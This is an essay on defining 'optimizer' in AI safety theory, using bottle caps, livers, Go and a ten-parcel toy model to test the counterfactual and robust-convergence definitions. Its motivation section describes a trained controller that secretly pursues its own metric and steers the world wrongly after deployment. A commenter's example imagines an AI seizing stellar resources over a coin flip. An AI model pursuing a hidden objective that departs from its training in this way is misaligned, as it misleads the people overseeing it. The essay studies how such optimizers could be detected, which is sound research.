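# Bottle caps and other passive constraints as tests for definitions of an optimizer

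## The bottle cap example and what it tests

In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that searches a range of permitted solutions for the one that scores best on an objective function, or a close approximation to it. Engineers use "optimize" more loosely, for example when they raise a nail factory's output of nails relative to the cost of its inputs. AI safety researchers use a wider notion still, calling anything that steers outcomes toward some objective an optimizer, including programs, people and natural selection. They disagree about what counts as an optimizer. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents and goals are), writes on its wiki page *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it.

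The bottle cap is a standard case for testing proposed definitions of an optimizer. Water in an open bottle eventually evaporates or spills. A cap, which is a rigid object of a certain shape that just sits there, makes the water far more likely to stay in. Making one outcome more likely resembles what an optimizer does, but most people who have written about the case deny that the cap is an optimizer. If making an outcome likely is not enough, a good definition has to specify what the cap lacks, and the existing definitions disagree about that.

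### Where the example came from

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, came up with the bottle cap example in a conversation with Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. Filan published it on 31 August 2018 in a blog post, *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*.

Filan's question was motivated by machine learning. In deep reinforcement learning, a training procedure adjusts a neural network until the actions it outputs earn a high reward in some environment. The finished network is a controller, which takes in an observation and returns an action. The training procedure is an optimizer, since it searches for networks that score well. The controller may or may not be one. It could be a large set of fixed responses, or it could compare possible actions and pick whichever scores best on some metric of its own, without the programmers knowing that it works this way. If that metric has so far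 stayed close to the reward, the programmers see good behavior and deploy the controller. If the metric and the reward then diverge in a new situation, the controller steers the world toward high values of the wrong quantity.

Filan wanted a definition that people could check against the code, because they ask whether a controller is an optimizer partly to avoid running it if it is, and a test that requires watching it run may come too late. The definition also had to work for someone who understands the code completely. Filan therefore rejected defining an optimizer as a system that people can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming that it nearly maximizes something. Anyone with the source code can compute the behavior step by step, so the system would stop counting as an optimizer for that person even though it hadn't changed.

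Filan raised the cap as an objection to a simpler proposal, that a thing optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher with the thing than without it. He did not consider the cap decisive, because someone could reply that such a simple object is easier to describe by its shape than by any goal. He added the human liver as a second case to get around that reply, but the cap became the better-known example. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used it within a year, and Dovetail lists it among the difficult cases that a definition has to handle. When a user of the forum LessWrong asked *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, another replied that this was still more or less an open research question and recommended Filan's post. Looking back on the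 post, Filan knew of no definition that met his requirements.

### Passive constraints, purposes and goals

A bottle cap, like a wall or an ear plug, is a *passive constraint*, an object that limits what can happen by its fixed shape or material, without sensing or responding. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) describes bottle caps in similar terms, as having no meaningful sensors or actuators (parts that act on the surroundings) and doing one job, possibly very well, in a very predictable way. A thermostat, by contrast, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on when the reading is too low. When a capped bottle tips over, the cap holds back liquid with the same fixed shape that held back vapor.

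The cap can seem like an optimizer partly because somebody designed it to keep water in. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's *purpose*, which is what some optimizer shaped it to do, from its *goal*, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. The cap has a purpose, but the optimizing happened earlier, when a human designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. An object with a purpose in this sense is an *optimized artifact*, whether or not it optimizes anything itself.

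Many passive constraints have no purpose. A boulder that dams a stream holds back water much as a cap does, but nobody put it there. A chess program, by contrast, has both a purpose and a goal. Programmers built it to win games, and while it plays, it evaluates many moves to find one that wins.

When a thing has both a purpose and a goal that guides its actions, the two can differ. Hubinger and colleagues give humans as their example. Evolution selected people, roughly speaking, for passing on their genes, but people mostly do not care how common their genes become, and some decide to have no children. Filan's controller would likewise have a purpose that came from training and a different goal that guides its actions. A bottle cap can fail at its purpose by leaking or cracking, but it has no other goal to pursue instead. It therefore matters for Filan's question whether a definition refers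 to a thing's purpose or to a goal that guides its actions. The cap's purpose is to keep water in, but that does not settle whether the cap is optimizing.

### How a case can count against a definition

Philosophers have long argued from cases like this. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, describes the usual pattern, in which one philosopher proposes that all Fs are Gs and another produces something that is intuitively an F but not a G. The most famous instance concerns the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. A person glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers would say she does not know the time. They generally took such examples, called Gettier cases, to refute the theory.

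A definition of "optimizer" can be too broad, covering things that are not optimizers, or too narrow, leaving out things that are. The bottle cap tests only for the first error. A definition under which nothing is an optimizer would classify the cap correctly but be worthless, so the cap has to be used alongside cases that people confidently accept as optimizers, such as the chess program or a crew building a house. Changing a definition only to exclude the cap risks excluding real optimizers too. Requiring moving parts, for instance, would exclude the chess program as well as the cap.

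The two errors also have different consequences for Filan's purpose. If the definition is too broad, engineers would flag every controller that performs well and would soon learn to ignore the warnings. An overly narrow definition would lead them to approve a controller without noticing that it pursues a metric of its own.

Another option is to keep the definition and give up the intuition. People once believed that whales were fish and that the sun was not a star. Weatherson points out that correcting such beliefs need not take new facts about whales or the sun. People can instead learn more about most of the things called fish, and find that living in water is not the most important thing they have in common. He thinks a theory may overrule some intuitions, though not most, if it does well enough on other criteria: it has no unacceptable consequences, it picks out a theoretically significant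 category, and it is simple. Intuitions count for more when they are strong and when they concern ordinary rather than far-fetched cases. Explaining why the mistaken intuition arises also strengthens the case for a theory considerably.

The bottle cap cannot be dismissed as far-fetched, because bottle caps are common, and the intuition that it is not an optimizer is fairly strong. Explaining that intuition away looks more promising. Weatherson recalls Gilbert Ryle's view that an action such as scratching one's head is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice replied, in effect, that head-scratching is voluntary, and that saying so only sounds odd when it doesn't matter whether the action was voluntary. A defender of a broad definition could similarly argue that the cap *is* an optimizer, but such a weak and uninteresting one that it sounds odd to call it that. Dovetail's researchers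 do something similar with simple physical systems that settle into a fixed state or set of states, which mathematicians call an attractor. Most attempts at a definition count such systems as optimizing. Dovetail's researchers tend to accept that result and add that the more interesting optimizers are the ones they call agents, but they do not accept the cap as an optimizer.

How much weight the bottle cap example should carry also depends on the definition's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes descriptive definitions from explications. A descriptive definition aims to fit the way people already use a word, so any lack of fit is an objection. A single actual counterexample makes it extensionally inadequate. A merely possible counterexample makes it intensionally inadequate, which is a failure by a stricter standard. An explication keeps the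 central uses of a word but deliberately departs from others to serve a particular purpose. Set theorists, for example, define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. This makes *x* a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary meaning of "pair". Mathematicians accept this because the definition preserves the one fact they need, that two pairs are identical exactly when their components match in order.

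Filan's request is closer to a request for an explication, since he wanted a definition that would help people find hidden optimizers in trained systems. On that reading, misclassifying bottle caps matters only if the definition would misclassify controllers for the same reason, and there is some ground for thinking it would. A controller that consists of fixed responses, which training selected because they earn reward, is roughly like a cap that keeps water in a bottle. Each reliably produces an outcome, but something else selected it for doing so. A definition that counts the cap as an optimizer may well fail to distinguish this controller from one that evaluates its options against its own metric. The analogy is loose, because even a simple controller reacts to what it observes and a cap does not.

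### States, targets and basins

Much of the dispute about the cap uses terms that Alex Flint adapted from the mathematics of dynamical systems in *The ground of optimization* (2020). A dynamical system is one whose state changes over time according to a rule.

The *configuration space* is the set of all states that a description allows the system to be in. Flint's system consists of a bottle, a cap and some water molecules, and its configuration space contains every spatial arrangement of the molecules, inside the bottle or outside it. The bottle and the cap are part of the system but do not vary in this description, so no configuration has the cap lying on the table.

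Within that space, the *target configuration set* contains the states that the system tends toward, according to whoever is describing it. For the bottle, these are the arrangements with all the water inside. There are many of them, since the molecules can move freely inside the bottle, but they make up a tiny part of the whole space if the water could otherwise be anywhere in the room.

The *basin of attraction* is the set of states from which the system evolves into the target set. For a ball in a valley, the target is the bottom and the basin is the whole valley, because the ball rolls down from anywhere in it. For the capped bottle, Flint takes the basin to be the arrangements in which the water is already inside. A drop on the table is not in the basin, because nothing about the bottle or the cap brings it back.

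A *perturbation* is an outside change to the system's state while it is running. Nudging the ball partway up the slope perturbs the valley system, and moving a single water molecule from inside the bottle to outside perturbs the bottle.

### A bottle with ten parcels of water

Real water has far too many molecules for easy arithmetic, so it helps to have a toy version. Divide the water into ten equal parcels, all of them inside the bottle at the start. Time runs in steps of one hour. In each hour, every parcel that is still inside leaves with probability *q*, independently of the others, where

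- *q* = 0.1 if the bottle is open;
- *q* = 0.001 if the bottle is capped.

For the moment, a parcel that has left never returns.

A configuration of this model is a list of which parcels are in and which are out, so the configuration space has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members. The target configuration set contains only the configuration with all ten parcels inside. Lifting a parcel out by hand, or putting one back, perturbs the system. As in Flint's description, the cap is not part of the configuration. It appears only in the value of *q*, which is constant over time and does not depend on where the parcels are.

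The two probabilities are invented, and most real bottles, open or capped, lose water much more slowly. The model keeps the large gap between the real open and capped rates, here set to a factor of one hundred.

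## The view that an optimizer is whatever makes an outcome more likely

Filan raised the bottle cap as an objection to a simple *counterfactual definition*, which compares an objective's score when a thing is present with its score when the thing is absent or doing something random. Filan gave two existing proposals as examples of this kind of definition, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, and one by Caspar Oesterheld, then at the University of Bremen. Both add conditions to the simple version, some of which affect whether the cap counts as an optimizer.

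### The case for judging by effects

To test whether a robot optimizes the tidiness of a room, someone can leave the robot in an untidy room for an hour, leave an identical room without a robot for the same hour, and compare the two. They do not have to examine the robot's internals or decide whether it has beliefs or desires. The same kind of comparison works for a company, or for natural selection, which has no mind to examine.

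People who worry about dangerous machines also care mostly about their effects. A machine that makes a disaster much more likely is a hazard whatever goes on inside it, and a definition that excluded it for lacking the right internal parts could wrongly reassure people.

The comparison can also yield a number for how much something optimizes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) likens the aim of measuring optimization to what Claude Shannon did for information. Information was a vague notion until Shannon showed how to measure it in bits, whatever the message was about.

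The approach has a drawback for Filan's purpose, because somebody has to run a controller, or predict what running it would do, before they can compare effects.

### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, needs two things: a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline that gives each outcome a probability. To score an outcome, add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

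score in bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

Someone who gets the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because outcomes at least that good make up a quarter of the total. Each further bit halves that share, so a score of 20 bits means an outcome in about the top one-millionth. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when an outcome is very unlikely. For example, producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries.

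Yudkowsky describes the baseline sometimes as random selection from the space of outcomes, and sometimes as what would happen if there were no optimization processes. A summary reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012) instead uses how improbable it is that a process's goals would be fulfilled if *that process* were absent. The difference in wording matters for a bottle of water, though it doesn't for many purposes.

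### What the cap scores

We can rank the outcomes for the ten-parcel bottle by how many parcels remain inside, with the open bottle as the baseline. In each hour, a parcel stays in the open bottle with probability 0.9. Ten parcels must each stay through ten hours for the bottle to keep all its water, which has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. Keeping all the water therefore scores −log₂ 0.000027, or about 15.2 bits.

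With the cap on, the probability that the bottle still holds everything is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The capped bottle averages 14.8 bits, including the occasions when a parcel or two escapes. The open bottle averages about 1.1 bits against its own baseline, only because it sometimes does better than usual by luck. By this measure the cap optimizes more than a room-tidying robot described by a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The robot's room would otherwise have had a one in 2,048 chance of being tidy, so the robot scores 11 bits.

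The cap's score depends heavily on the baseline, however:

| Baseline | Probability that all ten parcels are inside | Score for keeping them all |
|---|---|---|
| The same bottle, open for ten hours | 0.000027 | 15.2 bits |
| All 1,024 configurations equally likely | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Parcels scattered at random in a room 1,000 times the bottle's volume | 10⁻³⁰ | 99.7 bits |
| The same bottle with another cap of the same kind | 0.905 | 0.14 bits |

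In the scattered case, each parcel has one chance in a thousand of landing in the bottle, so all ten land there with probability 10⁻³⁰. The cap and the water behave the same way in every row. Most of the 99.7 bits come from whoever filled the bottle, since a cap can't bring in water that starts on the other side of the room.

The score also grows with time. After twenty hours it is 30.4 bits, because by then the open bottle would almost certainly have lost more. Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, suggests reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, which would give the cap a steady 1.5 bits an hour. This rate doesn't grow with time, but it still depends on which baseline is chosen.

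### Whether the baseline is a problem

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure of how much someone has optimized by getting one needs to reflect that. But whoever assigns the probability of getting a taco in each place has already answered the question that the measure was meant to answer. Another commenter worried that the measure made optimization a matter of ignorance, since nothing that happens is improbable to someone who knows everything.

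The worry about ignorance has a good answer. The relevant probability is how likely the outcome would be in the room without the robot, and learning more about that room can raise the robot's score as well as lower it. Instead of imagining the room without the robot, one can run a controlled experiment with two identical messy rooms and put the robot in only one.

An experiment does not determine which condition should be the control, though. For the cap, Filan mentions no lid, a lid with a hole in it, or a looser lid. A bottle manufacturer comparing two designs would use the old cap as the control and find that the new one scores almost zero. Each comparison is reasonable for measuring how much difference the cap makes relative to some alternative, but it is not obvious that any of them shows whether the cap is an optimizer.

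A high threshold would not help either. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. The coin already had an even chance of not landing heads, so the AI scores about 1 bit. Any threshold high enough to exclude the bottle cap, which scores 15.2 bits, would also exclude this AI.

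Another commenter there compared printing ten million identical bits with printing ten million bits that play as a nice song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, while the song scores less because far more strings would do. Yet a few lines of code can print the identical bits. Yudkowsky replied that the measure was never meant to capture how impressive a solution looks to a person who can see the shortcut. A solver who tried random strings and couldn't see the rule for judging them would find the identical bits harder. That is a fair defence of the number as a measure of how rare an outcome is, but it also means that the number leaves out how the outcome came about, which may be what separates the cap from the AI.

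Someone could accept the result and call the cap an optimizer. Altair goes some way toward this, defining "counterfactual optimization" as the difference between how far a system moves up the ranking and how far it would move on average from a range of starting conditions. Altair remarks that such measures let people talk more precisely about bottle caps as optimizers. A commenter objected on different grounds, arguing that the cap fails as an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in once its surroundings change.

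### Oesterheld's proposal

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) approaches the question from ethics. Preference utilitarians hold that people should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Stating that view in purely physical terms requires specifying which pieces of matter have preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld works with cellular automata, simple model universes made of cells that change state in steps under a fixed rule. A *structure* is a pattern of cells in one region at one time, and a *utility function u* assigns a number to each possible history of the universe.

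He then uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to ask how probable it is that a given structure has *u* as its goal:

P(*u* | structure) = P(structure | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(structure)

P(structure | *u*) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximize *u* would choose that structure. It is high when the structure serves *u* well and few alternatives serve it equally well. For example, entropy (roughly, disorder) rises in an environment that contains an animal, but it would rise just as reliably without the animal, so nobody infers that the animal wants more of it. The prior P(*u*) favours simple goals over complicated ones. Without this prior, the best explanation of any object would be a goal tailored to that exact object.

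The paper has no bottle caps in it, but some invented numbers show how the formula would treat one. Suppose that 1,000 different pieces of plastic could sit on the neck of a bottle and that ten of them would seal it. An agent who wants the water to stay in picks one of those ten at random. An agent who doesn't care picks any of the thousand. Before looking, give the water goal a probability of 1% and indifference the remaining 99%. After someone observes one particular sealing cap, the probability of the water goal becomes

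(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 50%.

If all thousand pieces served the goal equally well, as they might for raising entropy, the probability would stay at 1%. Suppose there is also a rival goal that only this exact piece of plastic can satisfy, with a prior of one in a million. An agent with that goal would be certain to choose this piece, but the goal's probability would still rise to only about one in 2,000.

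Oesterheld argues that in a purely physical world there is only the structure itself, so its "true intentions" do not really exist. To give the probability a meaning, he deliberately equates "*u* is the goal of this structure" with "maximizing *u* was the goal of an entity that chose this structure". Hubinger and colleagues distinguish these two as goal and purpose. The cap does well because the person who chose it wanted the water kept in, and the formula treats that aim as the cap's goal.

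The formula fails as a definition of an optimizer because it counts the bottle cap as one. Oesterheld was trying to work out whose preferences count morally, not to define an optimizer, but he does warn that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the moral total, and bottle caps could plausibly be among them.

### Describing the cap without goals

Yudkowsky's essay gives a way to exclude the bottle cap, as Filan acknowledges. Under its criteria, something with a high score should be treated as an optimization process only if describing its goal and power shortens the whole description of what happens, even counting the words needed to state the goal, and if there is no better description that avoids talk of optimization. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always comes up heads. There is no need to say that the coin *wants* to come up heads, because "the coin always comes up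 heads" fully describes its behavior.

Describing the cap as "a rigid object that seals the neck" predicts as much about the capped bottle as describing it as "something that wants the water to stay in". The first description predicts better once somebody unscrews the cap, because a rigid object will lie on the table while the bottle empties, and something that wanted the water in would presumably try to get back. Yudkowsky also has a separate category for useful objects, such as a Toyota Corolla, which he describes as an "optimized" physical object, measured by how well it serves someone's ends. On a full reading of the 2008 essay, the cap is an optimized artifact, and the 15.2 bits measure how unlikely the result was, not whether the cap was optimizing.

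Filan still felt somewhat uncomfortable with this defence. Some systems fall short of their objective in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and he thought that such systems should surely count as optimizers. For example, assuming that a chess program with odd habits is trying to win gives only a rough forecast of its moves, while its code predicts every move exactly, including the blunders. If a system doesn't count as an optimizer when another description predicts its behaviour better, then the chess program doesn't count as one either, just like the bottle cap.

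Yudkowsky accepts the underlying point, calling the condition an epistemic criterion more than a physical one. He says that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention what the person wants. Some people defend defining optimizers by what helps an observer predict them, but Filan had already rejected that kind of test for controllers.

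### The liver and the bank balance

Filan's second example avoids the issue, because a human liver has no short mechanical description. If his liver were missing or behaved very differently, he would die, earn nothing, and have much less money in the bank. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything else his liver could do that would make him much richer. A counterfactual definition therefore counts the liver as an excellent optimizer of his bank balance. Filan thinks it is more accurate to say the liver breaks down metabolites, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

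He explains the liver's link to money without treating money as its objective. Evolution shaped livers while selecting for creatures that reproduce, and the traits that help people reproduce are closely related to earning money. The liver also helps with digestion, which people need to stay alive and earn money. Others would say that livers and bottle caps are products of an optimizer rather than optimizers themselves.

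Flint answered that a person working to make money, together with the economy around them, is an optimizing system, and that the person's liver is a necessary part of it. But asking which part does the optimizing may be like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A car stops without its fuel pump, but that does not make the pump the true source of the car's motion. In such cases, Flint would drop the idea of an optimizer and ask only whether the whole system optimizes.

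Filan replied that this missed his point. He thinks a liver clearly is an optimizer, since it performs various tasks fairly reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable. His question was whether it optimizes his income, and he says it does not. Removing the liver changes both his blood chemistry and his bank account. So even someone who gives up looking for the part that does the optimizing still has to explain why a liver's effects on blood chemistry are better evidence of what it is for than its effects on a bank account.

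Removing parts is nevertheless the obvious way to search for an optimizer, and Altair proposes a version of it for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each square of a grid is either on or off. The test is to flip a few squares on a board that reliably reaches some highly ranked state, then run it again and see whether it still gets there. If changing certain squares ruins the result, the optimizer is "in" those squares. But Altair notes that flipping some empty squares could create a moving pattern that crashes into the optimizer. Success therefore depends on those squares being empty, yet it would be strange to call them part of the optimizer. The liver raises a similar difficulty, because a person's income depends on it even though income is not what the liver is working toward.

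One reader of Filan's post suggested considering how an effect comes about. The liver affects the bank balance only by affecting health, so health is the better candidate for what it optimizes. The reader saw that the same reasoning could go too far, since health in turn depends on the chemicals in the blood, and tracing effects back this way could imply that everything optimizes its own immediate physical effects. To prevent this, the reader proposed a penalty for complicated objectives, perhaps relative to the concepts of the person giving the description. Most people find "health" simple and the list of the liver's chemical jobs long, while a medical scientist might find the list simple enough to prefer. This gives a sensible account of the liver, but it does not help with the cap, because the cap acts on the water about as directly as anything can and "the water stays in the bottle" is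 a very simple objective.

### A Go player with a stronger player waiting

The cap and the liver suggest that counterfactual definitions are too broad. In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that they are also too narrow. He adapts the Frankfurt case, a type of thought experiment designed to refute the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. In one such case, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided against it, but the chip never activates. Alice seems responsible for the killing even though it would have happened whatever she decided.

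In Filan's version, he is playing Go, thinking ahead and choosing moves that make him more likely to win. Without his knowledge, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he starts playing very badly, dies or vanishes. Suppose that Filan would win 70% of the time and Shin 99%. Removing Filan then raises his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points. Under a definition that compares the world with him to the world without him, he counts as working against his own side, even though he is plainly trying to win.

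The ten-parcel bottle behaves in much the same way. If somebody is ready to put on a spare cap the moment the first one disappears, the first cap's score falls from 15.2 bits to 0.14, although it is doing exactly what it did before. A thing's score depends on what would have replaced it, which can be up to someone else.

Yudkowsky's own wording partly avoids this problem. If the baseline is a world with no optimization processes, Shin must be removed too, and beating an opponent by chance then looks very unlikely. But whoever sets up that baseline must already know that Shin is an optimizer and the chair is not. The definition can therefore be used to measure optimizers that people have already recognized, but not to find new ones.

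A commenter replied to Filan that the example depends on which goal one ascribes to the player. If he only wanted his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin was a mistake, and his score should reasonably suffer. But he may have wanted to win *by himself*, or to have fun, and he may have been pursuing either goal very effectively. The commenter recognized that, taken to an absurd limit, this reasoning implies that everything optimizes perfectly for doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, the commenter proposed requiring that ascribed goals be simple in some background language, and credited the approach to the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

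Changing the goal does save the verdict, since Filan cannot win by himself if he is not there. But the same change lets a bottle cap pass the test, because any outcome that names an object is impossible without that object. Requiring simple goals rules out bizarre ones but not the cap's, since "this cap keeps the water in" is hardly more complicated than "the water stays in".

The commenter also pointed out that agents can be mistaken, which is a difficulty for Kosoy's approach. Alice loves paintings and has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, so she presses it often, but it actually destroys them. Judged by effects, her goal is to destroy paintings. Averaging over the worlds she might be in, given her evidence, would fix this, because in most of them the button does what she has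 heard. But this requires assigning a probability to each world. If the same fixed probabilities are used for everyone, agents who started from different assumptions will look foolish. Using Alice's own probabilities means no longer judging her by effects alone. It also requires working out how she represents the world, which researchers call ontology identification and which the commenter considers the core problem.

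Filan notes that some other definitions handle the Go game well. He thinks Flint's definition counts him as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. That definition depends on where the game tends to end up from many different positions, and applying it doesn't require imagining the game without him.

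## The view that an optimizing system returns to its target from many starting points

Flint's definition counts a system as optimizing if it tends to evolve toward a target configuration set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps tending toward that set despite perturbations. This is a *robust-convergence definition*. To apply it, you ask where the same system would have ended up if it had started elsewhere or been disturbed partway, whereas to apply a counterfactual definition, you ask what would have happened without the optimizer.

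### What each clause requires

Flint uses "system" to mean everything involved, both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. His definition doesn't require separating these two parts, which is easy for a robot moving a vase but hard for a growing tree. Strictly speaking, his test therefore applies to capped bottles, not to caps. One commenter on his essay suggested extending the definition to individual objects by saying that an object solves a task if adding it to the surroundings turns the whole into an optimizing system for that task's target.

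The system must also *evolve toward* its target, which requires a process that takes time. Another commenter objected that this excludes a program that finds the minimum of a function in one pass, by differentiating it and solving the resulting equation.

The target set must be smaller than the basin, and it must stay the same after a perturbation. Flint illustrates the second requirement with billiard balls. If someone moves one ball while they are rolling, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement than they would have otherwise. Flint concludes that the table has no target, though someone could reply that "all the balls at rest" is a small target set that the table reaches every time.

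Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of perturbation, so it optimizes more strongly.

### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's main positive example is a short program that computes √2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and minimizes (*x*² − 2)² by gradient descent, repeatedly moving the guess a little way downhill. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and 1.413, and later guesses continue toward √2, about 1.414.

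Suppose someone pauses the program and overwrites the current guess with 2. The next step takes the guess to 1.2, and from there it climbs back along the same numbers as before. Most software can't recover like this. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using will probably crash the server or make it produce a wrong answer.

Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can store, which is too large for this function. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, −√2, which is also a minimum, and a very large guess makes the program overshoot further with every step. With the step size used here, though, every number between 0 and about 2.6 leads to √2. That basin is still far larger than the target, which is a single number.

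### Why the capped bottle fails

In Flint's description of the bottle, only the positions of the water molecules vary. The basin of attraction and the target configuration set are both the set of arrangements with the water inside.

Flint gives two reasons why this is not an optimizing system. One is that the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water stays where it was rather than moving from a wide range of arrangements into a narrower one. He compares it to a rock on a beach. Chemical bonds hold the rock's molecules together, so it tends to remain a rock, but nothing draws scattered molecules together into one.

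Flint's other reason is that the bottle does not recover from perturbations. If someone moves a single molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in. He says this restates the first reason. If stray molecules did tend to return, arrangements with a molecule outside would lead to the target and so belong to the basin, which would make the basin larger than the target set.

Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one, because the valley's shape brings the ball back when it strays. A bottle cap fails because its shape does not do this for water. Its passivity is not the reason, since the valley is just as passive. A commenter added the example of a metal bar that is hot at one end, which also seems to qualify because its temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution.

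### Staying in and coming back

Dynamical systems theory has separate terms for the two properties. Here φₜ(*x*) is the state that a system in state *x* reaches after time *t*.

- A set *S* is *forward-invariant* if, for every *x* in *S*, φₜ(*x*) is in *S* at all later times. States in the set stay in it.
- *S* is *attracting* if there is a larger set *B* around it such that, for every *x* in *B*, φₜ(*x*) enters *S* or gets arbitrarily close to it as time passes. States outside the set come to it.

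For an ideal cap that never leaks, "all the water is inside" is forward-invariant but not attracting. The bottom of a valley is both, at least for a ball that friction slows down. A satellite's orbit resembles the capped bottle, because an undisturbed satellite stays in its orbit but a nudged one settles into a new orbit and never returns to the old one. Flint accordingly denies that the satellite is an optimizing system. (Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system eventually settles into, which doesn't fit with his earlier verdict.)

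If one parcel is removed from the capped ten-parcel bottle, the probability that all ten will ever be inside again is zero, because the model has no way for a parcel to return. After ten hours, there is a 91% chance that the other nine are still inside.

For contrast, consider an uncapped bottle with a helper beside it. Each hour, the helper puts back each missing parcel with probability 0.9, while each parcel inside still escapes with probability 0.1. Each parcel is therefore inside at the end of the hour with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. The table gives the probability that all ten parcels are inside after ten hours.

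| System | All ten start inside | One starts outside | All ten start outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bottle | 0.003% | 0 | 0 |
| Capped bottle | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Open bottle with helper | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If the bottle starts full, the cap does much better than the helper, and a counterfactual definition would rank the cap higher. But only the helper's results are the same from every starting point. Because the helper is careless, a fairer target set would include every configuration with at least eight of the ten parcels inside. Only 56 of the 1,024 configurations meet that condition, and the bottle with the helper is in one of them about 93% of the time, wherever it started.

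Awkwardly, the capped bottle in the model does have an attractor. Because the cap leaks slightly and nothing returns, every configuration eventually leads to an empty bottle, and any parcel put back will leave again. Read literally, the definition makes both the open and the capped bottle optimizing systems for *being empty*. The open bottle is almost certain to be empty after 100 hours, and the cap only delays this to about 14 months. A commenter made a similar point about a bottle cap with water in it, which tends to dry out from many starting states.

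Flint's remarks on the universe as a whole suggest a reply. The universe is moving toward maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already close to that, so the target set takes up almost the entire basin. He concludes that the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system. The same reasoning applies to the drying bottle once we count where the parcels could be in the room. If the room has 1,000 times the volume of the bottle, 99% of the ways to scatter ten parcels leave the bottle empty. Flint also suggests judging a system only up to some chosen time, and over ten hours the capped bottle hardly empties.

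### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay, thought the definition was a useful perspective but not especially new. It describes what mathematicians already call an attractor, as Flint partly acknowledges. Kosoy also called the clause about perturbations redundant. A system that stays inside its basin after a perturbation will still evolve toward the target, because that is what being in the basin means, and the definition doesn't cover perturbations that push the system out.

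This view is right as long as perturbations are occasional and change only what the description allows to vary. Overwriting the square-root program's guess after every step would keep it from ever reaching the root, even if every new guess were within the basin of attraction. Turning the ball into a cube would stop it rolling, but a description that lists only the ball's position and velocity can't represent that change.

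Kosoy's point confirms what Flint said about his second reason for excluding the cap. The molecule that fails to return is not extra evidence against it. The case for excluding the cap rests entirely on comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin, so it depends on Flint having drawn the basin correctly.

Another reader doubted that comparing the basin with the target set should matter so much. A highly capable AI might have the single goal of keeping a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and stop caring once somebody disturbs the pieces. Its target set and its basin are identical, just like the capped bottle's, but it would be odd to deny that it is optimizing. Flint could answer that the description should include the people who might come near the board. Many states with an intruder approaching would then lead to states in which the AI has turned the intruder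 away, so the basin would be larger than the target set. I think that answer works for the AI, but it leaves open whether a fuller description would also give the capped bottle a larger basin.

Kosoy's larger complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. In Kosoy's view, an agent can steer a class of possible worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without that requirement, a list of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies than AI risks do. Requiring learning would exclude the bottle cap, but it would also exclude the ball in the valley and the square-root program. The requirement therefore suits a definition of an agent better than a definition of an optimizer.

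### Earlier accounts of purpose

One commenter was reminded of mid-century attempts to define purposeful behavior as robust convergence on a goal. Those attempts grew out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

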